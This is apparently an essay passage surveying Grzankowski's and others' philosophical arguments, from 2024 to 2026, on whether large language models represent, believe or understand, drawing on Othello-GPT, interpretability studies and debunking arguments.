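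Titus illustrates this with a puzzle about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. People tend to judge that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Bhatia showed in 2017 that Word2Vec, an early system that represents words as vectors, makes the same mistake, and he took this as a sign that such vectors might underlie human judgement. Titus replies that descriptions like Linda's occur near the word "feminist" more often than near "bank teller", so the model can repeat the human error without any grasp of what a feminist is. This is a good reply, and it shows that even a detailed match with human mistakes can be weak evidence of understanding.

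Titus accepts that intervening on a model's inner states could provide better evidence, but she warns that such an experiment must show that meanings explain the results better than word statistics do. She discounts one such study of BERT because researchers had given the model extra training on labelled examples to make it detect the structure they later found.

Othello-GPT does well by these standards. Nobody labelled any boards for it during training. The unreachable boards are also hard to explain by statistics alone, because no game in the training data could show which moves follow such a position. A defender of the statistical account could say that the network tracks the statistics by working out the board, but then the two explanations are compatible.

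Othello is an unusually favourable case, however, because the moves so far completely determine the board, whereas no amount of text determines what is in Ana's fridge. A network that reconstructs a board from moves gives us some reason to think that prediction can produce representations of the situation behind a text. It gives us much less reason to think that a chatbot represents milk, so Titus's scepticism on that question is still reasonable.

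### Boards, milk and mortgages

It isn't obvious that Othello-GPT represents a board, either. A program generated the 20 million random games, so nobody placed discs on a physical board. Grzankowski suggests that the network might represent an abstract entity, the Othello board, much as a thought can be about the number seven, which isn't a physical object. But because the moves determine the position, any state that indicates "E6 is mine" also indicates some very complicated fact about the list of moves, and it is unclear why we should say that the state represents the fact about the board and not the one about the moves.

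Philosophers have long asked the same thing about toads, which snap at flies but also at other small dark moving things. Does the toad represent flies, shadows or food? Grzankowski points out that biologists have made progress by designing experiments that distinguish between these possibilities, and he thinks interpretability research can do the same. For example, the discovery of "mine" and "yours" counts against the hypothesis that the network represents black and white. The unreachable boards help with the harder question. No legal list of moves leads to them, yet the network's predictions still fit the edited board, so we can explain those predictions in terms of a board but not in terms of a list.

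The answer to this sort of question can matter morally. Grzankowski imagines two models a bank might use to decide on mortgages, neither of which ever approves a Hispanic American applicant. One responds to a bizarre and financially irrelevant property that happens to coincide with being Hispanic American. The other represents applicants' ethnicity and uses it. He would shut down both, but he thinks only the second implements racism. We can't tell which is which from their decisions so far. We would have to look inside them, or find applicants who have one property but not the other.

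A chatbot that tells Ana how long milk keeps was trained on text that mentions milk many times, but it has had no contact with milk. Grzankowski mentions three ways one of its inner states might still come to be about milk, and leaves the matter open. The state might inherit its content from what people wrote, which is already about milk, although he thinks it isn't obvious that the model makes any use of what their sentences mean. People might also connect the state to milk when they reward good answers. He thinks this is the most promising option for a model without sensors, but he finds it puzzling because the model doesn't defer to its trainers or intend to refer to what they refer to. Finally, the state might get its content from its relations to the model's other states, without any link to the outside world, which is an internalist semantics.

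An internalist semantics is more plausible for numbers or board positions than for milk. Titus argues that when people notice that tables and chairs go together, they are responding to tables and chairs, not merely to the words. If meaning depended only on which words occur together, we would be wrong to think we can do this.

Coelho Mollo and Millière in effect combine inheritance from text with reward from people. They argue that a state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and if evolution, learning or training selected it for doing so. Text can provide the information, because what people write about milk depends partly on what milk is like. This connection is long and indirect, like the one most of us have to quarks and ancient cities. Training for accurate answers can then select the states that carry the information. Neither requirement involves intentions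 or deference, so Grzankowski's puzzle doesn't arise.

The worry remains that raters reward what they believe, whether or not it is true. This is less of a worry when a computer does the checking. For example, if developers reward code only when it passes its tests, a rater's mistaken opinion has no influence. But that training would presumably select states that are about programs, and would do little to select states that are about milk.

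Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that prediction alone might be enough in strictly rule-governed domains such as board games, which fits Grzankowski's reading of Othello-GPT. They also suggest that a model's states might represent the world in a way that matches no human concept. The chatbot might then have a state that is about something in Ana's fridge but not about milk. They draw a weaker conclusion than Grzankowski because they don't treat content as a sign of a mind or of understanding, while he thinks mindedness begins with content that guides what a system does.

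According to the description of *AI Understands. A Little. Part 2* (2024), from Blackman's podcast, AI "may not understand what it's saying but it does understand language". The wording may not be Grzankowski's own, but it could be read as a claim about what a model's inner states represent. A model could have states that represent grammatical number, for example, and use them because of what they represent, while having none that represent milk. It would then understand something about English without understanding what its sentences are about. Grzankowski is more cautious in his paper. He doesn't credit GPT-2 Small with competence in the verb "give", and he finds his possible spark in a network that has never processed a sentence.

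### Larger models

Both networks Grzankowski discusses are tiny by today's standards. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the Othello work with seven language models, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They concluded that all seven learned the layout of the board, and that they learned highly similar features. This makes it unlikely that the original finding was a quirk of one small network. But these models also learned from lists of moves, so the result doesn't show whether training on ordinary text leads a model to represent what the text is about.

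Zhang and colleagues tested circuits on subtraction and on multiple-choice science questions, in models with up to eight billion parameters. In one test on Google's Gemma-2, a circuit with 1% of the model's connections matched 80.3% of its right answers but only 54.4% of its wrong ones. This is partly because wrong answers tend to be close calls, which a small disturbance can change. In one comparison on Meta's Llama-3.1 that was limited to equally close calls, the circuit did slightly better on the wrong answers.

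Neither study meets Grzankowski's condition for ordinary language. Even a circuit that matched every answer the model gave, right or wrong, would show only which parts of the model produce the letter it picks on a science question. Researchers would also have to show that some of those parts represent the science, and that the model picks the letter because of what they represent.

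## August 2024 to June 2025: replies to those who explain understanding away

In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (August 2024), Grzankowski and two philosophers of biology, Downes and Forber, agree that LLMs predict tokens but deny that this is all they do. They are replying to people who think we can know that a model doesn't understand without looking inside it, because all it does is predict the next token. Grzankowski had already questioned the "mere" in "mere next-token predictor" in January 2024.

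### Play-Doh, WD-40 and genes

Everything an LLM does is also arithmetic, yet hardly anyone calls it just a number cruncher. Grzankowski and colleagues think this is because training adjusts the numbers in order to predict tokens, which gives the system the function of predicting them. A thing's function can change, but only if people both use it in a new way and develop it for that use. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. It became a toy because children played with it and the manufacturer started selling it as a toy and improving it as one, with new colours and moulds. WD-40 began as a product for displacing water from machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but the company doesn't seem to have changed the basic formula to make it lubricate better, so Grzankowski and colleagues think it is still just a water displacer.

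Developers optimise chatbots for new functions when they train them further to answer questions, give advice or write medical reports, so chatbots are like Play-Doh. The argument doesn't cover a model that has only been through the first stage of training. That model may tell a good joke if someone prompts it cleverly, but nobody has optimised it for jokes, so by the WD-40 standard it is still just a next-token predictor. Having the function of answering questions also doesn't amount to understanding them, just as a pocket calculator has the function of adding but doesn't understand addition.

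Their second argument is that saying models "just" predict tokens leaves out some explanations. Suppose one model answers questions about baseball and another gives baking advice. The first can say who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s but is bad at explaining how to whisk an egg. Both models predict tokens, so token prediction can't explain the difference. Someone defending "just" could reply that the models learned from different texts, but then the explanation is partly about baseball and baking.

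Grzankowski and colleagues compare this with the "gene's-eye view" in biology, which holds that natural selection acts only on genes. Some genetic elements spread by making extra copies of themselves, even though this disrupts the genome they belong to. Biologists have to consider selection on both the element and the whole genome to understand such cases, because the two conflict. They argue that, similarly, a model builds its text token by token but predicts well because it has also learned how tokens relate to one another in sentences and paragraphs.

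They think the comparison rests on a formal connection. In a simple kind of reinforcement learning, a learner has a weight *w*ᵢ for each possible response *i*, and gives that response with probability

*p*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ / Σⱼ *w*ⱼ

Success raises *w*ᵢ and makes the response more likely next time. If *p*ᵢ is the share of a population that behaves in way *i*, and success means having more offspring, this also describes natural selection. In the first stage of an LLM's training, however, gradient descent compares the model's prediction with the actual next token every time, so the model doesn't try responses at random and wait for a reward. The connection fits later training better, because people usually rate whole answers there. What they select is therefore larger than a token, as the comparison with genomes requires.

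Grzankowski and colleagues leave open whether LLMs use meanings. They distinguish "just a next-token predictor" from "stochastic parrot", since real parrots mimic sounds and don't predict words, while a next-token predictor might in principle be sensitive to meaning. They suspect that the debate about meaning will mostly depend on whether one accepts distributional semantics, the view that the contexts in which a word occurs can capture its meaning. This is a surprising position for Grzankowski, because in January he had expected progress to come from examining mechanisms, and no experiment on a network's activations can establish which theory of meaning is true.

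### When does a causal history debunk?

Ten months later, in *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), Grzankowski took on a wider target, arguments against attributing any mental states to LLMs. He wrote the paper with Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street of Google and Henry Shevlin of Cambridge, and all four contributed equally. They call the view that at least some such attributions are warranted "inflationism" and the view that none are "deflationism". In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) similarly criticize people who call LLMs "just" something simple without saying what ability the models lack.

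One deflationist strategy is to point to failures. If a model has an ability, it should succeed whenever that ability is enough for the task, so a failure on a slightly altered question lowers our confidence that it has the ability. The four accept this in principle but warn that failures can have other causes. For example, LLMs were notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". A tokeniser may split the word into "str", "aw" and "berry", which leaves the model without direct access to the letters, so the four compare the mistake to a limit of perception rather than reasoning. Current models rarely make this mistake, since they can spell a word out before they count. This fits their explanation, although the example is now so famous that a right answer about "strawberry" is weak evidence of anything.

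The other strategy appeals to causal history, which can mean either how developers trained a model or how it produces its outputs. Sometimes the point is that the history makes mental states superfluous. For example, a chatbot might report having conscious experiences. Its training text contains a great many people describing theirs, and this seems enough to explain the report without supposing that the chatbot has any. The four argue that such an argument has to meet two conditions:

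- **Competition.** Accepting the debunking explanation requires rejecting the mental one.
- **Better explanation.** The debunking explanation is the better of the two, for example because it assumes less.

"It's just multiplying matrices" seems to fail the first condition. We can explain why Ana went to the shop by what her neurons did or by her wanting milk, and most people don't think they have to choose. A deflationist who thinks the two kinds of explanation compete in an LLM has to explain why they don't compete in Ana, or else deny that she has desires. "It's just predicting the next token" has a further problem, because next-token prediction covers many different tasks. Someone who completes "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" has predicted a word, and one way to do that is to reason. A model might fail to learn reasoning from such examples, but we can't infer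 that from its training task alone.

The second condition is also hard to meet. We can prefer the simpler of two explanations only if they are otherwise equally good, and the four think these debunking explanations are too uninformative for that. "It predicts tokens" fits anything a chatbot might print. If we say instead that a model passed a false-belief test because it can track what people believe, we expect it to pass other tests of the same ability. A deflationist may reply that we can also derive a forecast from next-token prediction, that the model will fail when someone changes the details. The four answer that this forecast comes from a different hypothesis, that the model relies on superficial patterns, and that a system that predicts tokens may or may not do so.

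This is a convincing answer to slogans but not to more specific explanations, and the four say they aren't trying to rule out every debunking argument. GPT-2 Small finds "Mary" by crossing out repeated names. That explanation competes with the idea that the model understands giving, and it correctly predicts that the model will do worse when both names occur twice. Titus's explanation in terms of word statistics is also informative, because it predicts some of the mistakes a model will share with people. The dispute therefore depends again on how particular models work internally.

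The four concede that training does compete with consciousness as an explanation of a chatbot's reports of experience. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, explains why this case differs from that of the matrices. Two descriptions of one system at one time, such as its arithmetic and its psychology, can both be true. But if we already know how a system came to talk about feelings, real feelings would be at best redundant in explaining the talk. The same doesn't go for reasoning, even though the training text is full of that as well, presumably because a system can copy reports of pain without being in pain but can't keep solving new problems in logic unless some process in it does the reasoning.

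### Wrong history, no intentions?

A system's causal history might also rule out understanding. The four give the example of Bender, Gebru and colleagues' argument that training without a listener leaves a model with no communicative intent and no model of its reader. On this argument, a system with that history isn't a candidate for understanding, so the question of which explanation is better doesn't arise.

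Grzankowski and colleagues give two replies. The first is that nobody has shown that LLMs lack these things. People's writing depends on what they believe and want, so a model might learn to represent beliefs and wants to predict it. This is even more plausible when models are trained on human ratings, where the reward comes from a second model that estimates people's preferences. The sceptic would have to prove a negative, that none of this happens. The second reply is that even if LLMs lack something, we seldom know that it is necessary. For example, some theorists say that a system without a body can't be conscious, but cognitive scientists are divided on this, so an inflationist needn't accept it.

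These replies answer the demand for a model of the reader better than they answer the demand for communicative intentions. If a chatbot has an inner state that represents Ana as wanting to know whether her milk is safe, then it has some model of its reader. But to mean something by its answer, it would also have to produce the answer in order to get her to believe something, and it could represent her aims without having an aim of its own.

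The second reply also helps less here, because speaker meaning requires intentions by definition, while it is an open question whether consciousness needs a body. The reply is stronger for literal meaning, since Koch and Pepp have challenged the claim that it requires intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that they argued for that claim rather than assuming it.

In *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, Tiehen tries to prove that LLMs can't perform speech acts such as asserting or promising. He argues that they can't learn or understand causal relations, that understanding other minds requires a causal theory of them, and that nothing can perform speech acts without such a theory. His first premise is the most doubtful. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes a test in which Musker and Pavlick gave GPT-4 stories about objects such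 as an improvised mop, varying what the maker wanted, how the object was built and how someone used it. These factors affected GPT-4's judgements about whether the object was a mop much as they affect people's. Musker and Pavlick were reluctant to conclude that GPT-4 builds causal models, because their only evidence was its answers, but the result is a problem for anyone who thinks that it couldn't.

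### Modest inflationism and F-belief

The four defend "modest inflationism" and don't conclude that chatbots have minds like ours. They start from the fact that people readily attribute mental states to LLMs, and treat it as evidence about what words like "belief" cover, though science might overturn that evidence. They compare these words to "plant". Botanists can tell us that kelp isn't a plant, but if their category left out a large share of what everyone calls plants, we would suspect that they had picked the wrong category.

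The weight everyday attributions deserve depends on what the mental state requires. The four call a state metaphysically undemanding if, on some plausible account, having it takes fairly little. Their example is the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account of belief. On that account, believing that the milk has gone off means having an inner state that has that content and plays the causal role of a belief. They count knowledge, belief and desire as undemanding. Consciousness, rational deliberation, imaginative creativity and moral agency are more demanding because they tend to presuppose a richly integrated mind, so everyday attributions of them count for less.

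In a later paper, Shevlin draws a related distinction between "shallow" and "deep" concepts. Some people report having no mental images but can still tell whether two shapes match when rotated. We say they do the task without mental imagery, not that they have an unusual kind of it. This makes "mental imagery" a deep concept, because it covers only certain ways of doing the task. Shevlin thinks belief and desire are shallow concepts, which can apply to systems that work very differently from us.

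An obvious problem with relying on Fodor's account is that it may be false. The four don't claim that it is true. They say that if an LLM meets its conditions, we may say that the LLM has beliefs, provided we make clear that we mean beliefs in Fodor's sense. But this threatens to make their view trivial, because anyone could define "T-belief" as a state that varies with the temperature and then say that thermostats have T-beliefs.

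They reply that Fodor's conditions aren't arbitrary. Even if human belief involves more, such as self-awareness or emotional texture, the conditions pick out a simpler state that is real and mental in its own right, which they call "F-belief". An LLM with F-beliefs would then have something mental, not just something that satisfies a definition. This is a good reply if Fodor's account is incomplete, because F-belief is then part of what we have, but it is much weaker if the account is wrong. Some philosophers think that to have beliefs is to behave in ways that others can interpret as rational, whatever is going on inside. If they are right, F-belief may not be the core of human belief, and the four would need another reason to call it mental.

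Another version of the *Deflating Deflationism* abstract, by Keeling, Grzankowski and colleagues (2025), adds a practical form of modest inflationism, on which people may treat LLMs as having minds where it is useful, if they weigh the benefits against risks such as emotional dependency. That can be good advice whether or not any LLM has an F-belief.

Semantic understanding appears on neither list, although the four mention it as one of the capacities in dispute. It could go on either, depending on what understanding a sentence requires. It is about as undemanding as F-belief if it takes only an inner state with the right content and effects, but more demanding if it requires working out what a speaker is trying to do, as Bender and Koller hold. There may also be more than one kind of understanding to place. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and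 Queloz (2025) arrange three varieties in a hierarchy.

### More liberal views, and a critic

Cappelen and Dever argue directly from what chatbots do. LLMs can answer questions and make suggestions, they say, so LLMs have beliefs and desires. The four describe this as a broad defence of inflationism that stays neutral on consciousness. They too trust ordinary descriptions of what chatbots do, but Cappelen and Dever go further because they don't restrict themselves to lean versions of mental states.

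Goldstein and Levinstein instead take conditions from existing theories of the mind and check whether LLMs meet them. In the 2026 version of *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, they conclude that LLMs have robust inner representations, but leave open whether LLMs are disposed to act in the stable, goal-directed way that belief and desire require. They find the behaviour of LLMs in games suggestive but not decisive. They are more cautious about desire than modest inflationists are, and more confident about representation than Grzankowski was in 2024.

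Some of their evidence comes from models that, unlike Othello-GPT, were trained on ordinary text. Gurnee and Tegmark found that the activations of Llama-2 contain a rough map of where real cities and landmarks are. Other researchers traced the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku takes between prompt and answer. They found that the model activates features for a rhyming word before it writes the line that leads up to it, and that many of the same features are active for one concept in English, French and Chinese. A feature that doesn't depend on the language is hard to describe as about one particular word. But it could still be about something that texts in all three languages have in common, so the result only narrows down what the features might represent.

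Curtis-Trudel and Lennon are not persuaded by evidence of this kind. In the Conference on Philosophy of AI's *Book of Abstracts* (2025), they criticise the view that to have a belief is to have an inner representation with the right content, and that LLMs have such states or something close to them. They argue that neither probes nor interventions have uncovered representations of the right sort in state-of-the-art models. If they are right, nobody has found F-beliefs in these models. The four call the claim that LLMs sometimes have F-beliefs a working hypothesis, so the criticism doesn't refute them, but it means that the hypothesis needs support from inside the models and can't rest on how people talk.

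### What to believe before looking inside

In January 2024 Grzankowski held that a test result can show reasoning in a child but not in an LLM, because we lack the background knowledge about LLMs that would support the inference. The 2025 paper starts from nearly the opposite presumption. It quotes the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who says that if we had written to a pen-pal all our lives, we wouldn't need to see him to infer that he had a mind, and that it would be arbitrary to deny one to a machine that wrote equally well. The paper concludes that we should assume a correspondent who seems to have a mind does have one, until we find a reason not to. It grants that we have less to go on than when we meet a person, but holds that only chauvinism would make us start by denying that the correspondent has a mind.

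The earlier paper is about intelligence and the later one about belief and desire, but this difference doesn't help much. An F-belief is an inner state that has content and the right effects, and Grzankowski had argued that behaviour alone can't show whether a system has states that work because of their content. A natural repair would be to say that an LLM's training on human text is the reason to suspend the presumption, but the 2025 paper argues at length that facts about training seldom justify suspending it.

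A better way to reconcile them is to treat a presumption as what we assume until an inspection settles the question. We would presume that Block's machine had a mind until someone opened it and found the list of conversations. Both papers could then recommend the same research. Even so, part of the 2024 argument has to be dropped, because if good answers from an unfamiliar kind of system give no support to the idea that it has a mind, they can't support a presumption either. *Representation in large language models* (2025) avoids this problem with the more moderate claim that tests of behaviour can't show with certainty that a system relies on representations, but interventions can make us more confident.

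Grzankowski doesn't seem to have said publicly how he thinks the two papers fit together. In June 2026, his PhilPeople publication list had no later paper on whether LLMs understand, though it included a co-written paper arguing that AI research should aim to amplify human abilities. The closest thing to a statement of his own is the abstract of his February 2025 talk in Oxford, four months before the joint paper. In *Benchmarking Intelligence Better*, Grzankowski (2025) calls for "deep benchmarking", which would examine how a system completes a task as well as whether it succeeds. He thinks today's LLMs plausibly contain mechanisms that support some intelligent activities, but that these activities are "a good way off" from semantic understanding.

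If he still thought so in June, he was willing to say that a chatbot may believe that milk goes off without understanding the sentence "Milk goes off." That is coherent, since a dog can believe that there is food in its bowl without understanding any sentences. But the dog can see and smell the food. If a chatbot doesn't understand what people have written about milk, we need another explanation of how its belief came to be about milk.
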